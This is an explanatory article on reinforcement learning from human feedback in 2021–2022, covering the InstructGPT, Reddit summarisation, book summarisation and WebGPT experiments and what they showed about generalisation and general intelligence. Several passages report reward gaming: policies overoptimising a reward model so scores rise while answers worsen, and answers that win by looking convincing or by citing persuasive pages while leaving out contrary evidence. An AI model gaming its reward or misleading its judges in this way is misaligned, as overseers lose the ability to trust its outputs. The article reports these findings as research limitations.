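# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2021–2022: what it showed about generalisation, and why hopes of general intelligence were disappointed

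## How training on human feedback works, and what it means for it to generalise

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. People compare several outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3 and announced the resulting models, called InstructGPT, in January 2022. ChatGPT followed that November and grew out of the same research.

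OpenAI's paid judges preferred the largest new model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. The model also followed some instructions in languages and formats that were rare in its extra training. This second finding bears on how far such training generalises beyond its own examples, and on whether it was bringing general intelligence any closer. The models of 2021 to early 2023 fell well short of general intelligence. Knowing exactly what the training rewarded makes it easier to interpret what their results did show.

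### Why GPT-3 continued instead of answering

GPT-3 (2020) is a base model, meaning it was trained only to predict text. It takes a passage split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training on a large body of internet text adjusts its parameters (175 billion in the largest version) so that the tokens that came next in the text get higher probabilities. To write, the model picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats.

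That procedure does not distinguish between a question to answer and a question to continue. In one example from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the prompt asks for an explanation of the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with a list of similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a sensible prediction, since a line like that on a web page could easily come from a list of exercises. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind InstructGPT, gives a similar example in French, in which a request for a short story about a time-travelling frog got three more story assignments in reply.

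John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who worked on the project, suggested on the podcast Talk RL in October 2022 that a raw model is something like an ensemble of everyone who wrote on the internet, and that the prompt determines whose style it writes in. The model has no way to rule out that the user wants a joke or a riddle.

Users could work around this by putting examples in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, distinguishes zero-shot prompting, where the model gets only an instruction, from few-shot prompting, where it also gets several worked examples. If a prompt contains three questions with good answers and then a fourth question, the most likely continuation is another good answer, which is what the user wants. The base model therefore already had much of the ability users were looking for, but they had to find the right prompt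 to get it, and training on human feedback was meant to make that search unnecessary.

### Three steps: examples, comparisons, reinforcement

The first step trains the model to imitate human answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, or labellers, who wrote answers to prompts. The labellers invented some of the prompts, and others came from customers who had typed them into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying its models. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with their answers. This supervised fine-tuning used next-token prediction, as GPT-3's earlier training had, but on text in which good answers follow requests.

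*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes two limits of imitation. The training objective does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from harmless ones, such as choosing a different synonym. It also pushes the model to reproduce all the human examples, including the poor ones. Another reason to go beyond imitation is that people can often recognise good work that they could not produce.

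The second step therefore collects comparisons. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI broke each ranking into pairs: four answers give six pairs, nine give 36. On rankings for some 33,000 prompts it trained a reward model, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters whose last layer puts out a single number in place of token probabilities. Training minimises this loss:

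$$L(\theta) = E_x\left[\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{(y^+,\,y^-)} -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ is the answer in each pair that the labeller preferred, and $y^-$ is the other. $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\theta$ is the set of parameters that training adjusts. $E$ is the average over all prompts with rankings. $K$ is the number of answers in a ranking, which form $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. The sum runs over those pairs, and the fraction in front divides by their number so that a prompt with nine answers does not count six times as much as a prompt with four. The logarithm is natural, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability.

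Suppose the reward model scores one answer 1 point above another. Then $\sigma(1) = 1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so the higher-scoring answer is predicted to win about 73% of human comparisons. A gap of 2 predicts 88%, and a gap of 0 predicts an even split. With the 1-point gap, the pair adds 0.31 to the summed loss if the labeller chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if the labeller chose the other one. In the second case, training narrows or reverses the gap.

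The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of pairwise choice. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins. As with Elo, only differences matter. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so OpenAI set the zero point by convention, at the average score of the labellers' own example answers. The rewards therefore predict which of two answers a labeller will prefer, but labellers did not always agree. Ouyang and colleagues found that two labellers made the same choice about 73% of the time, which matches the figure in the worked example only by coincidence.

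In the third step, reinforcement learning, people no longer take part. The fine-tuned model, now called the policy because it is a rule for choosing outputs, writes an answer to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable.

The algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). A separate network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect, and PPO raises the probability of choices that did better than the estimate and lowers the probability of those that did worse. Several updates on the same batch of samples can change the policy too much and ruin it. PPO therefore tracks the ratio between a choice's probability under the new policy and its probability under the policy that produced the sample. Once that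 ratio has moved about 20% in the favoured direction, moving it further does not improve the objective that PPO maximises. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 with no limit.

PPO restrains each update. A long series of small updates can still carry the policy a long way, and the full objective for InstructGPT has two more terms to deal with that:

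$$\text{objective}(\phi) = E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi^{RL}}}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi^{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{pretrain}}\left[\log \pi_\phi^{RL}(x)\right]$$

Training adjusts $\phi$, the parameters of the policy $\pi_\phi^{RL}$, to make this quantity as large as possible. $\pi^{SFT}$ is the model after supervised fine-tuning, and it stays fixed. $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability a model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. The first average is over $D_{\pi_\phi^{RL}}$, the prompts paired with the answers the current policy writes for them. In the second average, $x$ is a passage of ordinary text from $D_{pretrain}$, GPT-3's original training data. OpenAI set the weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 0.02 and 27.8.

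The pretraining term, weighted by $\gamma$, rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well. OpenAI added it after scores on public tests of reading comprehension and translation fell in early runs, and OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) notes that it worked better than increasing $\beta$.

The term with $\beta$ is the KL penalty. Its average is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model saw in training, the range where that model's scores are meaningful. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, also relied on it to keep the text coherent. They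 had asked people to judge only style, so nothing else in the reward would have stopped the policy from producing nonsense in the right style.

The penalty can change which of two answers scores higher. For example, suppose two answers are each 200 tokens long. In answer A, training has made each token about 22% more probable than it was under the fine-tuned model, which adds 0.2 to the logarithm of its probability. In answer B, each token is only about 2.5% more probable, which adds 0.025.

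| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Log of the probability ratio, over 200 tokens | 40 | 5 |
| KL penalty at β = 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Score after the penalty | 1.2 | 1.4 |

On reward alone A wins. After the penalty B wins, and the next updates will move probability from A towards B. With the pretraining term left aside, that movement stops only when all answers have the same score after the penalty, and at that point the policy has a simple form:

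$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best possible policy is the starting model with its answers reweighted by reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) draws the natural conclusion: the starting model acts as a prior belief about what to write, and the reward as evidence that updates it. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) sets out the same result with $\beta$ written explicitly, and the size of $\beta$ turns out to matter a lot. At 0.02, a lead of just 0.1 in reward multiplies an answer's relative odds by $e^5$, or about 150. A lead of 1 multiplies them by $e^{50}$, a number with 22 digits. The penalty was a fairly light brake, then, and a policy pushed all the way to this optimum would follow the reward model even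 in small preferences, including mistaken ones. That is the route to overoptimisation, where the score rises while the answers get worse.

### From long games to single answers

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, used the method to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, and about an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Others had already learned rewards from human comparisons on small problems, but Christiano and colleagues made this work with deep neural networks, with people judging less than 1% of what the agent did. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes how, in 2018, Ibarz and colleagues added human demonstrations at the start of training, which is similar to the imitation step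 above. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language with GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. They asked labellers to pick the best of four texts and took the KL constraint from earlier work on dialogue. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues trained larger models on the single task of writing summaries, and supervised the labellers much more closely. InstructGPT applied the same method to more or less anything a customer might type.

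An agent in an Atari game makes a long series of moves, each changing what it faces next, and is trained to maximise its total reward. Ouyang and colleagues instead trained their language model on single responses, in what they call a "bandit environment", after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine, where each pull gives one payout. The environment presents a prompt, the policy writes a response of at most 1,000 tokens (perhaps 750 English words), the reward model gives one score for the whole response, and the episode ends. OpenAI ran 256,000 such episodes on about 31,000 different prompts.

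The model chooses its tokens one after another, so in a thin sense each answer is a sequence of actions, but no token changes anything outside the answer. The model never ran a piece of code, saw it fail and tried again, and it was never rewarded for an early reply that made a later one easier. Even in chat, which made up about 8% of the customer prompts, the reward covered only the next reply. Schulman said in the *Talk RL* interview that having only "like one time step" was part of what made the simple approach work. He thought a reward that arrived only at the end of a long conversation would probably require a different method, and he expected to need one at some point.

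OpenAI's WebGPT, a 2021 model, was an exception. Its training episodes covered searching the web, collecting quotations and then writing an answer. InstructGPT had no such training, so any skill it had at tasks lasting hours or days would have had to come from GPT-3's pretraining or from luck.

### Four tests that go by one name

A model generalises when it behaves as intended on inputs that were not in its training data. That definition covers very different achievements, and much of the confusion over InstructGPT comes from failing to distinguish them.

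The easiest test of generalisation uses new prompts of the same kind as those in training. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets. This rules out memorised answers, but the test prompts were still familiar in kind, since the new customers were using the same web page for much the same purposes, mostly brainstorming and various sorts of writing. OpenAI's main preference figures come from this kind of test.

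A test with new judges checks whether the model has learned something people generally like or only the tastes of the 40 or so labellers who trained it. OpenAI ran this test with labellers who had produced none of the training data. In a separate experiment, it checked whether reward models trained on some groups of labellers could predict the choices of another group. The new labellers had not gone through the original screening, which made the test a little harder. However, they came from the same hiring firms, and OpenAI cautioned that broader groups of users needed more study.

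New kinds of task, or new languages, take the model further from its fine-tuning data. More than 96% of that data was in English and very little of it concerned code, so a sensible reply to an instruction in French, or to a question about a program, suggests that the model learned something more general than a set of English habits. This result excited people, but French and code were not new to the underlying model, and Schulman attributed the success with other languages to carry-over from that earlier training. Fine-tuning taught the model to treat a request as a request, and this practice carried over to French and code. The evidence was also informal, because Ouyang and colleagues did not measure these behaviours and picked the prompts in their published examples to illustrate them.

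Tasks too hard for people to judge pose a different problem, because the training signal itself fails. A French speaker can tell whether a story about a frog is any good, but a labeller who cannot follow a long technical argument can only reward the version that looks right, and the reward model will learn to predict that preference. An evaluation by the same labellers would not reveal the failure, since they would prefer the convincing wrong answer in the test too. Detecting it takes an independent check, such as a problem whose answer the experimenters know and the judges do not. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their work did not directly face the problems that arise only with systems more capable than people. Even very good results with new customers, new judges and new languages would not show whether the method works on tasks people cannot judge.

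### What counts as general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a larger claim than any of these. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The wording dates from April 2018, when The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported on the new charter. The definition requires both autonomy and breadth, and ties both to work that people pay for.

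Other definitions are looser. OpenAI's own *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", which drops the autonomy and economic criteria and leaves open how to measure "smarter". Schulman doubted that there would be a clear moment when AGI arrived. He expected people to proclaim one model after another as AGI, then find after using it for a while that it was not quite there. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), a new statement of principles from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, focuses less on a future AGI and more on the present.

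How close InstructGPT looks to AGI depends on the definition. Someone who thinks of AGI as being smart across many subjects could reasonably feel that InstructGPT had brought it closer, because the model answers questions on nearly anything, sometimes in languages its trainers had barely used. By the charter's standard, the model still had a long way to go, because most valuable work takes more than one reply and its training on human feedback scored only single replies.

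## Summaries, books and web answers: the results on single tasks

Before OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions in general, it tried human feedback on one task at a time. Three of these experiments, published between September 2020 and December 2021, trained models to summarise Reddit posts, summarise whole novels, and answer questions with the help of a search engine. Labellers could read a Reddit post in a minute or two, but they couldn't read a novel for every comparison, and few people can judge an answer about science or history without looking things up. The two later experiments therefore had to change what the labellers looked at.

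### Reddit posts, then news articles

People who write long posts on Reddit often add a one- or two-sentence summary marked TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). Stiennon and colleagues filtered about 3 million such posts down to 123,169 and kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens so that their length would vary little. About two thirds of the posts were about relationships. They fine-tuned models built like GPT-3 on these summaries, collected 64,832 human comparisons between pairs of summaries, and then applied reinforcement learning.

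Labellers compared each model's summary with the one the poster had written. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times that size trained only to imitate the posters' summaries. A feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still, partly because it wrote longer summaries, which can cover more. Correcting statistically for length lowered its preference rate by about five points, to roughly 65%.

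The labellers could check each summary against the whole post, since no post was longer than 512 tokens. Before seeing the post, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who knew the story would have missed. In one sample, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

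The reward model learned a good deal about content from these judgements. When a summary swapped the roles of the people involved, the larger reward model scored the correct version higher 97% of the time. It was less reliable about length. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model gave the higher score to the improved version less than two thirds of the time, while people chose it about three quarters of the time. Schulman said on Talk RL that this kind of consistent bias worried him more than random noise in the ratings, and gave people's preference for longer answers as an example.

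The Reddit-trained models summarised news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with no further training. Labellers scored the summaries from 1 to 7. All the models in this table have 6.7 billion parameters.

| Source of the news summary | Average length in characters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with example summaries in its prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| Model that imitated Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |
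| Model trained on human feedback about Reddit summaries | 175 | 5.25 |
| Model that imitated news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| The news sites' own summaries (the reference) | 314 | 5.54 |
| The article's first three sentences | 475 | 6.23 |

Training this model to imitate Reddit summaries made it no better than the base model at summarising news, but training with human feedback on Reddit summaries did help. Differences in summary length explain some of the gap between the two Reddit-trained models, but no more than half, based on Stiennon and colleagues' estimate of how scores rise with length.

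The feedback model also scored within 0.3 points of the reference summaries, but this is a modest achievement, because labellers preferred the article's first three sentences to either. To check whether this preference was a mistake, the researchers went through 143 of the comparisons. In 20 of them, the first three sentences had scored at least 3 points higher than the reference summary. Of those 20 reference summaries, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. The reference summaries came from the "highlights" on the news sites, which were often written for readers who had already seen the headline.

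So the model passed the easiest test of generalisation, on new posts of a familiar kind, and a mild version of the test on new kinds of task. A news report differs a lot in subject and style from a post about a first date, but the job was still to shorten a piece of English and keep the point. The reward model also generalised to news summaries, where it agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9%).

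The Reddit experiment did not test whether a model would have done equally well by imitating good summaries that labellers had spent the same amount of time writing. The comparisons had taken thousands of hours, and the team could not afford to pay for as many hours of writing.

### A novel in 200 pieces

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, chose a task that people could not judge quickly. A labeller needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it. The model could not read a book in one go either. GPT-3 took in 2,048 tokens at a time, and the training books, mostly novels, averaged more than 100,000 words. The solution was to work upwards from small pieces:

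1. A fixed program cuts the book into pieces of about 600 tokens, at chapter or paragraph breaks where it can. An average book gives about 200 pieces.
2. The model summarises each piece in at most 128 tokens. Its prompt also includes as many of the preceding summaries as will fit, so that it has some of the story so far.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries in order, and the same model summarises the result. About 20 summaries now cover the whole book.
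4. The program joins up to eight of those at a time and the model summarises again. One more round usually produces a single summary of the book.

Every step was a short summarising task, so one model could do all of them and labellers could train it on any step separately. Labellers wrote example summaries and compared pairs of summaries written by the model, and reinforcement learning treated each short summary as a separate episode. A labeller took about two minutes to compare two summaries of one of the 600-token pieces.

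This speed had a drawback. Labellers judged each summary only against the text that the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of the model's earlier summaries. Labellers could not tell whether those were true to the book, so they would give full marks to a faithful summary of a mistaken one.

For the final test, the researchers paid two labellers to read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to appear in GPT-3's training data. The labellers wrote their own summaries, then scored the models' summaries and each other's out of 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes received those scores too, so the model occasionally matched human quality, for about one book in twenty, but on average its summaries scored well below human ones.

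Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries from any single step, because mistakes at each level passed up to the next. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand. The model was given only that passage and reported a marriage proposal, though the rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance. One summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Labellers complained most about confusion between characters, and many summaries read like a list of events. A better model might fix some of these faults, but others come from splitting up the book. For example, a small clue early in a mystery can drop out of the summaries before anything shows that it mattered.

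The labellers could check every part but not the whole. Twelve hours of reading revealed failures that the two-minute comparisons had missed, but most hard tasks don't allow a slower check like this.

The results on generalisation were mixed. The early rounds of training used only the first 10 to 13 pieces of each book and the one summary that joined them. A model trained only on these did about as well on complete books as a model trained on all levels. It had learned to handle later chapters, and summaries of summaries of summaries, without any feedback on them. But adding feedback on the higher levels did not bring the expected improvement, and the last of the largest models was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues had no good explanation and could not rule out a bug. One suspicion was that the inputs at higher levels were often muddled, and labellers agreed with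 each other less when the text made less sense.

The book project also addressed the question the Reddit experiment had left open, because the same trained labellers now produced both the examples and the comparisons. For a 6-billion-parameter model working on the 600-token pieces, training on 5,000 examples plus 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as training on 10,000 examples. Training on 10,000 of each clearly beat training on 20,000 examples, and each comparison took about a third as long to collect as an example. Collecting examples was a good use of labellers' time at first, but collecting comparisons was a better one once the gains from imitation had begun to flatten.

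### Answers with sources attached

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser and had it answer questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of almost anything. At each step, the prompt contained the question, part of the current page and a summary of what the model had done so far, and the model responded with one command. The commands let it search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back or quote a passage. The browser saved each quotation with the page's title and web domain. When the model issued the command to stop, or reached its limit of actions (100 in the tests), it got a new prompt with the question and the saved quotations, and wrote an answer that cited them.

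GPT-3's training data did not include these commands, so contractors first recorded about 6,000 demonstrations in a version of the browser made for people. They then compared about 21,500 pairs of the models' answers. Over 90% of the questions in both sets came from the Reddit forum.

The best version of WebGPT imitated the demonstrations, wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one that the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-n or rejection sampling. It did not use reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred its answers to the plain imitation model's 68% of the time. With reinforcement learning instead of best-of-n, the figure was 58%, and combining the two added little. WebGPT's main results are therefore good evidence that a reward model can pick out better answers, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning helps.

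Labellers preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. A model that only imitates people would not normally get past 50%, although it could by making fewer slips. WebGPT's answers also beat the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For that comparison, Nakano and colleagues removed the citations and hired new contractors, who got only brief instructions. This was a modest but useful test with new judges, since five contractors had supplied about half of the project's data. However, the Reddit answers were an uneven standard, because many questions on the forum get only a few low-effort replies.

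*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) was a harder test, with 817 short, unfamiliar questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. Learning to predict web text prepares a model poorly for these questions, because web text repeats the misconceptions. Within a family of models, the largest were generally the least truthful. An answer like "I have no comment" counts as true, so the benchmark also measures how many answers are both true and informative.

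| | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with its best prompt | 58% | 21% |
| WebGPT | 75% | 54% |
| One person with internet access | 94% | 87% |

The second column is the fairer comparison, because with that prompt GPT-3 declined to comment on about half the questions, while WebGPT nearly always tried to answer. WebGPT did much better than GPT-3. But although it had beaten its own demonstrators on forum questions, on this test it was far behind a person with a browser and about two minutes per question.

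Part of the trouble was that WebGPT sometimes quoted highly unreliable pages, as Nakano and colleagues found. Asked whether you will succeed if you dream of something and make a wish, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. They suspected that the change from forum questions to trick questions caused the problem, and proposed training on questions written to mislead. A small experiment was consistent with this. They asked about 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, phrasing each question in a sceptical, a neutral and a believing tone. The believing versions seemed to draw more inaccurate answers, but the sample was too small to be sure.

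The judging method probably contributed too. Schulman pointed out on Talk RL that the raters did not necessarily know anything about the topics. They had to judge whether each claim was common knowledge or supported by a reliable source, but did not have to check independently whether it was true. People who had studied neither science nor history could therefore give usable judgements on questions about them. However, an answer could also do well by citing pages that looked convincing and leaving out contrary evidence. Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure encouraged this, saw early signs of it, and expected it to get worse with more capable models.

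So the labellers could check whether the sources supported an answer, but not whether it was true. WebGPT succeeded on familiar questions and did reasonably well with new judges. It handled misleading questions better than GPT-3 but was still unreliable on them. It had less difficulty with plain trivia questions. When GPT-3 could use the output of a WebGPT model trained only on demonstrations, its accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 58.7% to 69.5%, although the extra training included only a few hundred trivia questions. Much of that gain presumably came from being able to look things up.

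### What a comparison costs

In the full procedure for comparing two WebGPT answers, a contractor read both, rated the sources, marked how well each claim was supported, scored several qualities separately and then gave an overall verdict. The reward model learned only from the verdict, and "much better" counted the same as "better". Schulman said on Talk RL that it was frustrating to get one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, from a process that "might've taken like half an hour".

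Nakano and colleagues report that a comparison took about 10 minutes on average, rather than half an hour, partly because labellers could usually skip most of the steps. At that rate, 21,500 comparisons still take about 3,600 hours. One bit per comparison is an overestimate, because labellers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. If either answer is equally likely to win, one labeller's choice gives only about 0.16 bits of information about another's.

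Collecting more human comparisons improved the reward models slowly. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8% for WebGPT and about 1.1% for the Reddit summaries. OpenAI also tried adding the extra ratings to the training, but they didn't help much.

But the number of bits in training data can be a misleading measure of its value. Wu and colleagues noted that a written example may contain thousands of bits and a comparison less than one, yet comparisons taught their model more per hour once it had a reasonable start. Most of the information in an example concerns how one person happened to phrase a summary. A comparison gives information about which summary is better, which is what the training is meant to teach.

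Written comments might combine the two advantages. The guest on *Talk RL* thought critiques and edits were promising, and *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports an early success. It used only 100 pieces of written feedback to produce improved summaries, then fine-tuned a model on them. People preferred that model's summaries to human ones 51% of the time, give or take 5 points, compared with 35% for InstructGPT's.

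### From one task to many

Stiennon and colleagues thought their method could work for any task where people can compare outputs, including dialogue, translation and question answering. They also suggested that learning from feedback on many tasks together might reduce the amount of feedback needed. Their results gave good reason to expect large gains on ordinary requests, even from small models, since a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained with feedback had beaten one with 13 billion trained without it.

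There was also reason to expect some carry-over to unfamiliar material, from Reddit to the news or from a book's opening to its ending, but the model was still writing summaries. In the closest thing to a test on a new task, Wu and colleagues informally tried adding a line to the book model's prompt at every step, asking it to answer a particular question about the text. By their own count, the outputs correctly answered 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries, though they still tended to contain stray bits of summary. A model trained only to summarise had partly followed a different instruction. This small, unblinded result hints at what training on varied instructions might do.

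The experiments gave less reason for confidence where labellers could see only part of what mattered. A wider range of tasks would include more of these cases, such as code that a labeller cannot run or medical advice that only a doctor could correct. It would also include more standards of quality. Nearly 65,000 comparisons had gone into teaching a model what makes a good summary of a Reddit post. A reward model for general use would have to learn what people want from a poem, a product description and an explanation of tax law, and labellers' hours could not grow as fast as the range of customers' requests.

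## InstructGPT: what the measurements showed

For InstructGPT, OpenAI took most of its prompts from people who were already using its models, and covered no single task as thoroughly as it had covered Reddit summaries. Labellers therefore most often judged the requests that customers made most often. This choice of prompts accounts for much of InstructGPT's success, and it limits what anyone can conclude from the results.

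### What OpenAI trained and tested

OpenAI found about 40 labellers through the hiring platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and screened them for skill at spotting sensitive content and for agreement with the researchers' rankings. Of the 19 who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

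The prompts for the three training steps came from different places:

| Training step | Written by labellers | Sent by customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Rankings for the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

Labellers had to write most of the early prompts because customers seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. OpenAI often made several of those 11,295 prompts from one instruction by swapping the worked examples, so there were fewer distinct instructions than prompts. Among the customers' prompts, 46% asked for open-ended writing, 12% were questions with no source text and 11% asked for ideas. A language classifier put the share of English at about 96%, but it made mistakes, and Ouyang and colleagues thought the true share might be 99% or higher.

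OpenAI compared several versions of GPT-3 at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. These were the base model, the base model with worked examples in its prompt, the supervised fine-tuned model, and the model after reinforcement learning, both with and without the pretraining term. InstructGPT normally refers to the version with that term. Reinforcement learning used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model at all three sizes. OpenAI trained the models it offered to customers on the same human feedback, but with a slightly different method.

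The main test set had 3,196 prompts, fewer than two per customer on average, and half of them were no longer than 49 tokens. Labellers scored each answer from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for particular faults and then ranked the answers. During training, labellers had put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final test OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. This made the test somewhat harder for InstructGPT, which had been trained to the earlier standard.

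### How often labellers preferred InstructGPT

The table gives the results for the largest InstructGPT model. Every opponent is a version of GPT-3 with the same 175 billion parameters.

| Opponent | Labellers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% (± 3) |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% (± 4) |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on labellers' example answers | 73% (± 2) |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% (± 4) |
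| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% (± 4) |

The best-known figure, an 85% preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3, comes from the easiest comparison, in which GPT-3's prompt had no worked examples to stop it from continuing a request instead of answering it. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good examples, and the team kept those that led to the highest reward-model scores. With these examples in GPT-3's prompt, the preference for InstructGPT fell to 71%. In the Bradley–Terry formula, an 85% preference corresponds to a score gap of 1.7 and a 71% preference to a gap of 0.9. If the formula holds here, a prompt that took two people an hour each to find closed about half the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, and a longer search might have closed more.

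The test prompts may also have favoured InstructGPT. Customers had written them for an earlier InstructGPT model, so the prompts tended to be phrased as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues therefore ran a second test on prompts that customers had sent to ordinary GPT-3 models. These were often texts to continue, such as a numbered list of baby names that breaks off after the second name. The results were much the same, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. This is better evidence than the 85% figure, because InstructGPT still did better than GPT-3 on prompts that suited GPT-3.

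The boxes labellers ticked give some idea of what they liked. InstructGPT more often attempted the right task, kept to explicit limits such as a maximum number of paragraphs, and used language suitable for a customer assistant. Sexual and violent content was too rare in either model's answers to show a difference.

New labellers, who had supplied none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original ones. OpenAI also split the original labellers into five groups and trained reward models on the rankings of four groups at a time, testing each model on the group left out. The models predicted the preferred answer 72.4% of the time for labellers whose rankings they had trained on and 69.6% for those left out. Guessing would give 50%, so about an eighth of the models' advantage over guessing was specific to the labellers they had trained on.

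That is a small loss, so InstructGPT had not merely memorised the preferences of 40 people. But all the judges came from the same hiring firms, and neither test had specialists such as doctors or tax lawyers judge answers in their own fields. The people who wrote the prompts did not judge the answers either, so labellers had to guess what each customer wanted.

### A million examples from public datasets

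FLAN and T0, both from 2021, offered a cheaper way to teach a model to follow instructions. Researchers added a written instruction to each item in existing public datasets, for tasks such as labelling a film review positive or negative, so they did not need to collect new human judgements.

OpenAI fine-tuned one copy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, using about a million examples from each collection. It used the reward model to decide when to stop training, which should have helped both models in a test of labellers' preferences, but labellers still preferred InstructGPT's outputs by nearly four to one. On the seven-point scale, the FLAN and T0 models scored higher than plain GPT-3 and about the same as GPT-3 with worked examples.

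The FLAN and T0 models also did worse than the supervised model, which had been fine-tuned on only about 13,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred the FLAN model's answers to the supervised model's only 30% of the time, and the T0 model's only 27%, although Ouyang and colleagues called both models "slightly worse" in the preprint's introduction. A large part of InstructGPT's lead over these models therefore came from supervised training on the right kind of request, before any reinforcement learning.

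Ouyang and colleagues gave much the same explanation. Public datasets tend to contain tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of what customers wanted. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. They also suspected that public datasets lacked the variety of real requests. A test built from short questions with fixed answers might well have given the opposite result. They thought the most broadly capable instruction-following model would be trained on both kinds of data.

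### Made-up facts and TruthfulQA

About 12% of the test prompts were closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a supplied article, where the answer should use only information in the prompt. On these tasks, labellers found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's, averaged over the three model sizes. This is a substantial improvement, but about one in five of InstructGPT's answers still included something invented, even though the prompt contained the source text.

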